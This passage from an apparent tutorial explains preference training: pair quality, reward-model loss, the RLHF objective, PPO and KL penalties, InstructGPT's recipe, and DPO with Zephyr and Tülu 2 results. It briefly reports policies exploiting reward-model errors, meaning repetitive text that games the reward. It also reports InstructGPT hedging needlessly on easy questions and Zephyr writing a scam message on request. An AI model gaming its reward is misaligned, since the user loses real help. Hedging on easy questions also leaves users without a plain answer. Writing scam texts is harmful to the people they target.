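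This settles only part of the dispute. The best program the researchers found for the SmolLM3 base model solved 58.4% of the maths problems, while the post-trained model solved 82.8%. Post-training therefore did more than make it easier to reach a score the base model could already reach, unless the researchers missed a better program.

Preference training can account for some gains of this kind. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, notes that developers can build pairs automatically from a correct and an incorrect solution, and that pairs of this type have improved maths and instruction following. The Tülu 3 models, which Lambert and colleagues tested before and after DPO, show where the gains fall:

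| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH) | 31.5 → 42.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 | 63.4 → 59.9 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 → 81.1 | 82.1 → 82.6 | 82.4 → 85.0 |
| Chat answers preferred by an AI judge (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 → 33.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 | 30.4 → 49.8 |
| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 29.3 → 29.3 | 48.6 → 46.3 | 55.7 → 55.4 |

The chat scores rose most consistently, as the hypothesis would predict. Maths scores also rose, by about ten points, in the two smaller models but fell in the largest. A change of format would not easily explain a gain of that size. Recall of facts did not improve in any of the models. Most likely, preference training made good reasoning more reliable without adding much knowledge. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of three already has the skill in some sense, but raising that to two out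 of three is a large improvement for a user who asks only once.

### What makes a pair useful

Two datasets of the same size can have very different effects. Geng and colleagues (2025) proposed the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair matters more than how good either one is. Without using a judge, they took the preferred answer from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model in the same family. The preferred answers did not need to come from a model stronger than the one being trained. *Olmo 3* (2025) applied the same principle to answers that no longer worked as training material on their own, and found that they became useful again when paired with even worse answers.

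In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) later found a serious limit to this approach. They took a DPO dataset of answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge, and kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, one larger and one smaller. Training a small Olmo 2 model on the original data raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 points on average across several pairs.

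Their explanation is that any two models differ in style as well as quality. Suppose the larger model uses headings in a fraction p of its answers and the smaller one in a fraction q. A rule that looks only at headings can then identify the preferred answer with accuracy

½ + ½ × |p − q|

If p is 80% and q is 30%, the rule is right 75% of the time. The model in training can therefore satisfy many of the comparisons by copying the larger model's style, without giving better answers. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help, because the gap between p and q stays the same. With many models, the one that uses more headings is sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, so the rule is less useful. Adding more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the models that Curci and colleagues trained.

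The size of the quality difference between the two responses in a pair also matters. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 AI-rated pairs, into three groups by the gap between the two ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO separately on 5,000 pairs from each group. The pairs with the largest gaps gave the best results, and those with the smallest gave the worst.

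Label noise would explain some of this. A label that is right 83% of the time, the rate implied by labeller agreement in the previous section, carries about a third of a bit of information. A label that is right 55% of the time carries less than a hundredth of a bit, so it would take more than forty of them to provide as much.

Close pairs still have some value. Pang and colleagues got better results by using DPO on the clear pairs, then supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the close ones. A model learns little from comparing two good answers, but it can still learn by imitating either one. Close pairs may also be more useful for training a reward model than for DPO, since OpenAI's 2020 reward models did better when OpenAI kept the low-confidence labels. But the two results come from different tasks and different kinds of labeller, so the training method may not explain the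 difference.

### Deciding whether to collect more

A developer can estimate the value of more data from the data already in hand:

1. Set aside a test set of comparisons on prompts that do not appear in the training data. OpenAI went further for InstructGPT and kept each user's prompts on one side of the split.
2. Shuffle the remaining pairs and form nested subsets of, for example, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 pairs, each containing the one before.
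3. Train on each subset from the same starting model, ideally several times. Plot how often the result agrees with the labellers on the test set, doubling the number of pairs at each step along the horizontal axis.
4. Spend a small part of the budget on improving some of the existing pairs, by adding second and third labels, fresher answers or answers from more models. Train on the improved set and add the result to the plot.

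In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so the 56,000 extra labels gained about 3.3 points. If the trend continued, another 3.3 points would require 448,000 more labels. Doubling the size of the reward model gained 1.8 points without any new labels. If improving 10,000 existing pairs raises accuracy by 2 points, that is a better use of money than doubling a dataset of 64,000.

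The test set has to be large enough to detect such small gains. With 1,000 comparisons and an accuracy of around 70%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, which is more than the gain from one doubling. With 10,000 comparisons, it is about 0.5 points. Accuracy also depends on how close the pairs are. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched labellers' choices on 80.7% of pairs where they rated one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of near-ties. A test set full of near-ties would therefore produce a nearly flat curve even if more data were helping, so clear and close pairs are worth plotting separately.

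Agreement with labellers is only a proxy for better answers, so people should also compare the final models trained on the smallest and largest subsets. Someone who knows what the labels were meant to reward should also read a sample of the answers. OpenAI's labellers in 2019 favoured copied text, so a plot based on their choices would have shown copying as an improvement.

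## Training a reward model and optimising against it

RLHF turns the stored comparisons into scores, then trains the policy to earn high ones without moving too far from the reference model.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters and replaced the layer that produces token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. This number is the model's score, r(x, y), for a complete answer y to a prompt x.

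Training fits these scores to the Bradley-Terry model. Write y_w for the preferred answer, y_l for the rejected one and σ(z) for the Bradley-Terry formula, 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is the difference between two scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

In the pair about the new dog, labellers preferred an idle question to confident bad advice. If an untrained reward model scores the question 0.2 and the advice 0.5, the difference is −0.3, so the predicted chance of the labellers' choice is 43% and the loss is 0.85. Training raises the question's score and lowers the advice's score. The size of the gradient for each score equals the probability the model gave to the wrong choice, here 0.57. Once the question leads by 1, the predicted chance is 73%, the loss is 0.31 and the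 gradient size is 0.27. At a lead of 3, the gradient size is only 0.05, so pairs that the model already predicts well have little further effect.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. OpenAI therefore shifted the trained reward model's scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also compares only answers to the same prompt, so a score of 2 on one prompt does not mean a better answer than a score of 1 on another.

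When labellers rank several answers, the loss is the average over all the pairs in the ranking. OpenAI scored each answer once and reused the score in every pair, so a ranking of nine answers took nine runs of the model instead of the 72 needed to score each pair separately. It trained for only one pass over the data because more passes quickly led to overfitting. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss, but their training was less stable, so OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter model for policies of every size. To test whether reward models could predict the choices of people whose labels they hadn't been trained on, OpenAI split its labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% by those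 in the group left out.

Labellers often disagree. If 60% of them prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.6, which means the scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. An ideal reward model's score differences would therefore reflect how divided labellers are, but those of real models may not. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models gave similar score differences to pairs on which labellers disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when the training data included every labeller's vote. The usual practice of keeping only the majority vote makes this worse because it removes the minority's votes before training.

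### The objective and its exact solution

The RLHF objective from the first section, J(π), is the policy's average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). Without the KL penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. For example, a model asked for a poem would write the same poem for everyone.

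With the penalty, the objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by exp(reward/β). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it. Leaving out x:

1. Write the objective as one sum: J(π) = Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].
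2. Take the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearrange it: r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z.
3. Put this expression for r(y) into the sum. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, so J increases only when the divergence between π and π* decreases. That divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when π equals π*, so π* maximises J. DPO starts from the equation in step 2.

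Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With beta at 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the new probabilities.

| | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |
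| Answer B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | below 0.001 |
| Answer C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | above 0.999 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| KL divergence from reference | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 2.30 |

With beta at 1, B is more common than C, although C has the higher reward, because C was rarer in the reference model. The policy's objective is 1.06 − 0.30 ≈ 0.77. Staying at the reference model would give 0.50, and always answering C would give 2 − 2.30 = −0.30.

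Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the reference model is the prior belief about what to write and the reward is the evidence. This separates two ways RLHF can fail, since the reward can define the wrong target distribution or the training algorithm can fail to reach the right one.

### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

With a low β, the formula exaggerates the majority's preference when people disagree. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely under the reference model and 60% of people prefer A, so A's score is 0.41 higher. Full optimisation multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.41/β), or 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β at 1, the policy gives A 60% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. With β at 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or 58 to 1, and the policy gives A about 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities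 and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO can amplify a majority's preferences by several orders of magnitude in this way.

This is harmless, or even useful, when the 40% are mistaken. If 60% of labellers recognise the correct answer to a factual question, users are better off with a model that gives it 98% of the time. It does harm when the 40% have different tastes. In an example from *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. A user who is also in the minority on formality and level of detail gets a model that is wrong for them in all three respects. The reward model can't distinguish mistakes from differences in taste, because a 60/40 split produces a score difference of 0.41 in either case.

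Two papers propose changing the penalty. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* splits the KL divergence into two parts, one that favours varied answers and one that favours answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. Standard RLHF weights both with the same beta. Separate weights let a developer keep answers varied without also tying them closely to the reference model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a penalty under which the trained policy would reproduce the split in human preferences. The standard penalty with a beta of 0.1 would turn a 51% to 49% split into 60% to 40%. The proposal is meant only for prompts that have no single correct answer, so someone has to identify those prompts.

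### Does training only reweight existing answers?

If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, multiplying by exp(reward/β) leaves that probability at zero, however high the reward. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert describes the optimal policy as a tilted version of the reference model that stays within the answers the reference model could already give. This is the mathematical basis for the claim that preference training only reweights what a model can already do.

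Taken literally, the claim rules out almost nothing. Language models compute token probabilities with a function that never outputs exactly zero, so every possible text has some probability and any policy is a reweighting of the reference model. But the rarer an answer is under the reference model, the more reward it needs to become common. For an answer with reference probability p to make up about half of all outputs, its reward must exceed that of the other answers by roughly β × ln(1/p). If β is 0.1 and the answer appears once in a million samples, the required difference is only 1.4.

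Sampling is the tighter limit in practice. InstructGPT's policy generated 256,000 answers during training, and the algorithm could reinforce only those. A one-in-a-billion answer would almost certainly not have been among them unless training on other answers had already made it more likely.

Reweighting can also look like a new ability. If a model gets each step of a 20-step solution right 70% of the time, it gets the whole solution right about once in 1,250 tries. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. In the formula, training has multiplied the probability of a correct solution by about 450, but a user would say the model has learned to solve the problem.

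### Sampling, scoring and updating

Nobody can use the formula directly on a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Developers approximate π* by training in a loop:

1. The policy writes one answer to each prompt in a batch. OpenAI used batches of 512 for InstructGPT.
2. The reward model scores each complete answer.
3. The reference model computes the probabilities it would have given to the same tokens, and the software subtracts a penalty of β × ln(π/π_ref) at each token.
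4. The algorithm adjusts the policy to make the tokens of better-than-expected answers more likely and those of worse-than-expected answers less likely. The loop then starts again with new answers.

Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, while the reference model gives them 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. The logarithms of the ratios are 0.22, 0 and 0.41, for a total of 0.63. With beta at 0.02, OpenAI's setting for InstructGPT, the penalty for this answer is 0.013. A token would earn a small bonus instead if the policy assigned it a lower probability than the reference model does. The average of these totals over many samples from the policy estimates the KL divergence.

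To judge whether an answer did better than expected, PPO uses a value model, which estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. If the value model expected 0.4 and the answer earned 1.0, the difference of 0.6, called the advantage, is positive, so PPO makes those tokens more likely. PPO therefore needs four large models at once: the policy, reward model, reference model and value model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI started the value model as a copy of the reward model. It kept the value model's parameters separate from the policy's, because updates to a shared model could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

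The remaining danger is a single update that goes too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited this with clipping. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip() keeps ρ within the given range and ε is usually 0.2. A token with a probability of 10% and a positive advantage gains credit as its probability rises, but only up to 12%. A token with a negative advantage gains no further credit once its probability has fallen to 8%. If an update moves a token in the wrong direction, the formula still counts the full damage. On seven simulated robot tasks, where a score of 0 meant random behaviour and 1 the best result, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without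 any limit.

Clipping limits how much the policy changes with each batch of answers, but these changes can accumulate. Over InstructGPT's 500 batches, steps of up to 20% could have changed the policy almost without limit. The KL penalty is based on the policy's total distance from the reference model, so it restrains this cumulative change. It also discourages answers unlike those used to train the reward model.

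### Setting beta

The right beta depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. This makes values from different projects hard to compare. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tried a range of betas and had people rate the results. Ratings were best when beta was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when there was no penalty or when beta was 2.

A fixed beta does not guarantee a fixed distance. In 2019, OpenAI found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. It therefore chose a target divergence for some experiments and let a controller adjust beta after each batch, as described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*:

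error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 6 and the current divergence is 9, the error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, and beta rises by 2%. At that rate, beta takes 35 batches to double. Schulman and colleagues had used a coarser rule for the divergence between successive policies, doubling beta when the divergence was more than 1.5 times the target and halving beta when the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5.

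Adaptive controllers can react too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward under PPO with an adaptive controller began to fall midway through training. By then the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward, but at a much higher divergence. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) combined a controller with a hard limit, discarding every run that ended with a divergence above 20 because, in the researchers' experience, such runs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward. Lambert notes that most developers have since returned to a small fixed beta or dropped the penalty.

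### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. In the three-answer example, the best of four samples is C 34% of the time, B 53% and A 13%. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 1.21.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives a formula for how far this moves the output from the reference model:

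KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The result is 0.64 for four samples, 1.8 for 16 and 3.2 for 64. When the same answer can come up more than once, as in the example, the true figure is lower (0.52 for the best of four). Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, large shifts require very many samples. Reaching a divergence of 10, OpenAI's target for happy story continuations, would take about 60,000 samples per answer, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning generates only one.

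Best-of-n is still a useful way to check the reward model before reinforcement learning. It involves no beta, value model or unstable updates, so if people don't prefer the highest-scoring of 16 answers to a random one, the problem is probably in the reward model.

### Curves to watch during training

The average reward should rise and then level off. On its own, this shows only that the algorithm is working, since the policy may be exploiting errors in the reward model. Developers therefore also plot the policy's divergence from the reference model. Lambert warns that a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model. He shows a healthy run in which a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model was trained on automatically checked answers. The reward climbed over about a million answers, while the divergence rose and then fluctuated.

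Korbak and colleagues point out that in Anthropic's 2022 experiments, the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point. Moving from a divergence of 1 to 4 then brings as much reward as moving from 4 to 9, so each equal gain in reward requires a larger increase in divergence. The closed-form solution does not explain this relationship.

Training may also stop well short of the best reward available at a given distance from the reference model. OpenAI tested this in 2019 with a small model and a known reward. It estimated the optimal policy by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(reward/β). After 2 million training samples, PPO's reward was still clearly below the estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap. It is also useful to plot average answer length and human ratings of samples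 from several stages of the run.

### InstructGPT as a worked case

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It chose them with a test of how closely they agreed with researchers, and how well they recognised sensitive content and answered delicate prompts. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. More than 96% of the data was in English. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so OpenAI trained and tested the models against somewhat different standards.

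Training had three stages:

1. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the labellers' demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass, but human ratings continued to improve, and OpenAI made 16 passes.
2. It trained the 6-billion-parameter reward model on the labellers' rankings.
3. It trained the policy with PPO on 31,000 customer prompts that had no human labels, using each about eight times. The starting point was a separate model, fine-tuned with two passes over the demonstrations and some pretraining text.

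Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. The prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

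Better instruction data did not fully explain the gain. OpenAI also fine-tuned two copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a public collection of academic language tasks, FLAN for one and T0 for the other. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Most items in these collections have short, checkable answers, while more than half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

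InstructGPT's other improvements over GPT-3 were uneven. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, no less without that instruction, and far more when told to be biased. It was no better on two tests of social bias. It also hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that the outcome couldn't be predicted accurately. OpenAI suspects this was partly because it told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

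Pretraining GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model used 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the reinforcement learning stage used 60.

The training also weakened some of the model's existing abilities, a loss OpenAI calls an alignment tax. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt.

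| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows OpenAI's remedy, the version it named InstructGPT. Alongside each PPO update, the model also trained on ordinary next-token prediction, with eight passages from GPT-3's pretraining data for every PPO answer. Labellers liked the result about as much as plain PPO, but it only partly recovered the lost performance. Without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 under PPO, and adding the pretraining text raised it only to 15.2. SFT alone had already reduced the score to 15.8, which means that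 much of the loss came before reinforcement learning.

A stronger KL penalty did not replace the need to train on pretraining data as well. When OpenAI raised beta to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the reward dropped sharply and the reading scores still did not recover. This is probably because the penalty only measures divergence on the training prompts, which were customers' requests, so it does little to protect behaviour on other kinds of text. The pretraining data covers much of that text directly.

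### What has changed since InstructGPT

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its commercial interface, and many early projects copied their training recipe, which is now mostly of historical interest. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* describes a move to simpler algorithms that save memory because they need no value model. One of them, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. GRPO is especially popular for training on reasoning tasks.

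Developers are also dropping the KL penalty from many recipes, mainly where an automatic check replaces the reward model and leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and Kimi K3's recipe has no reference model. Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward for TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, so they set beta to zero.

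For such agents, a more pressing problem is that the policy in training drifts from the version that generated the samples. The software that generates text can also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, training was stable when tasks took fewer than 5 turns and became less stable beyond 10. Newer methods therefore leave out tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions, instead of penalising distance from the starting model.

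## Training directly on comparisons with DPO

DPO relies on the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which links every reward function to its optimal policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this link to turn the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy.

### The derivation in four steps

The derivation starts from the previous section's formula for the best policy, π*, with its normalising constant Z(x).

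1. Solve for the reward. The proof of that formula already includes this step: r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x). This is only useful if the model in training is flexible enough to represent π*.
2. Substitute this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ). This assumes that people's choices fit the formula. If people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores would fit.
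3. Cancel the normalising constant. Both rewards contain β ln Z(x), and Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so the subtraction removes it. This requires only that both answers respond to the same prompt. It also removes the sum that made the exact solution unusable on a real model.
4. Read off the loss. Put the policy in training, π, in place of π*, and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeller's actual choice:

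loss = −ln σ( β ln[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β ln[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

Minimising this loss leads to π* only if the pairs cover the answers that matter, because the loss includes only the answers in those pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical guarantee that quantifies the effect of poor coverage. It uses a coefficient that equals 1 when a policy gives each answer exactly as often as the data do, and 1,000 when a policy always gives an answer found once in a thousand samples of the data. The guarantee depends on the highest coefficient among all the policies the model could become. If that coefficient is 1,000 rather than 1, an equally tight guarantee requires a thousand times as many pairs.

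The quantity β ln(π/π_ref) serves as a reward model's score, and researchers call it the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function has a matching policy whose implicit reward differs from that function only by a constant for each prompt. These constants affect neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so writing rewards this way loses no generality. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this result.

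### The gradient and a worked example

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β × w × ( ∇ ln π(y_w | x) − ∇ ln π(y_l | x) )

where w = σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, which pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. As in reward model training, the weight w is the predicted probability of the wrong choice, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly count for more.

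Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −35, and β is 0.1. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. After an update, the policy gives the two answers −39 and −43. The preferred answer's log-probability has risen by 1 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 8, a difference of 9. Multiplying this by β gives a margin of 0.9, and the loss falls to about 0.34. The last two rows of the table show a policy that has moved in the wrong direction and one that has moved much further in the right direction.

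| Preferred | Rejected | Margin | Predicted chance of the labeller's choice | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −35 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| −39 | −43 | 0.9 | 71% | 0.341 | 0.29 |
| −50 | −33 | −1.2 | 23% | 1.463 | 0.77 |
| −35 | −60 | 3.0 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.05 |

At the start, the model is about 150 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one, but the pair has the same weight as any other because DPO only measures movement from the reference model. A pair counts as "ranked wrongly" when the policy has moved towards the rejected answer. Log-probabilities of −42 for the preferred answer and −46 for the rejected one would also give a loss of 0.34, even though the preferred answer has become less likely. This problem is known as likelihood displacement.

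Beta determines how far the policy must move from the reference model to satisfy a given preference. A margin of 1 requires a gap of 10 when β is 0.1 but only 2 when β is 0.5. A large β therefore lets the policy satisfy the comparisons while staying close to the reference model, as in RLHF.

The weight also matters for stability. Rafailov and colleagues tried an older method, unlikelihood training, which raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's without the weight. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts repeated the word "when" for line after line. The researchers attribute this to pushing down the rejected answer's probability without limit.

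### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the sentiment task, GPT-2 Large continued the opening words of film reviews. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used a sentiment classifier to label all six pairs. The classifier also supplied the true reward, so they could plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. The baselines were PPO, unlikelihood training and supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Over 22 runs with different settings, DPO earned the highest reward at every divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's scores.

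The summarization experiment started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts, and used the human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 project. GPT-4 then compared the resulting models' summaries with human-written ones. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. DPO's best win rate was also higher than best-of-n sampling's. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate fell to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

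Human judges preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, and they agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with each other. GPT-4 tended to favor longer, more repetitive summaries, so the researchers used a version of the judging prompt that asked for concision.

For dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. Of the methods that needed little compute, only DPO produced answers that beat the dataset's preferred answers, with GPT-4 as judge. It did about as well as using a reward model to pick the best of 128 samples. This task had no strong PPO baseline, since the researchers found no prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the base Pythia model.

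GPT-4 preferred some poor answers in this task. When a user asked for help with an essay on the civil rights movement, the DPO model wrote that African Americans were the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States at the time. The dataset's preferred answer was a question about what the user wanted to write about. GPT-4 judged the DPO answer more helpful because it gave more detail.

### Zephyr and Tülu 2

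Few developers used DPO in its first months. Lambert says in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that it took time to find the right data and settings, above all a surprisingly low learning rate. Two open models then showed that DPO worked for general assistants.

The first was Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then applied DPO to UltraFeedback, which has four answers to each of 64,000 prompts, all rated by GPT-4. They used the highest-rated answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Always picking the lowest-rated answer would have made the pairs less varied and easier to tell apart. Each training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

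They also tested which stages were necessary. In the table below, MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, and AlpacaEval measures the share of answers that GPT-4 prefers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
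| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Final Zephyr: SFT, then three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Without SFT, the model did not learn the format of a conversation and kept printing speaker markers after answering a question. Training it to imitate the preferred answers did not help, so DPO's gain came from the contrast with the rejected ones. One pass of DPO clearly improved the MT-Bench score, but the change on AlpacaEval was smaller than the margin of error. The final model scored higher on MT-Bench than Meta's much larger Llama 2 Chat 70B (6.86), but remained weak at maths and coding.

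Tunstall and colleagues list GPT-4's biases as a judge among the limitations of these results. They also did not train the model for safety. When asked for a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one and added a disclaimer.

Later in 2023, Ivison, Wang and colleagues applied Zephyr's data and settings to Tülu 2, a family of models built on Llama 2 (*Camels in a Changing Climate*). The same settings worked at all three model sizes. For the largest, with 70 billion parameters, three passes over the data took about a week on a 512-core TPU system. The table shows scores before and after DPO.

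| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| Questions in many languages (TydiQA) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| Average length of AlpacaEval answers | 1,248 → 1,437 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 1,011 → 1,414 |

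Chat scores rose and general knowledge hardly changed. Answers became 15% to 40% longer, so part of the AlpacaEval gain may come from the judge's bias toward longer answers. Multilingual scores fell a lot in the two bigger models. Ivison and colleagues suspect that training almost entirely on English data caused this, and suggest adding other languages at both stages. They also found that UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and left that test out of their comparisons. Zephyr's reported TruthfulQA score is therefore unreliable.

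### Running DPO

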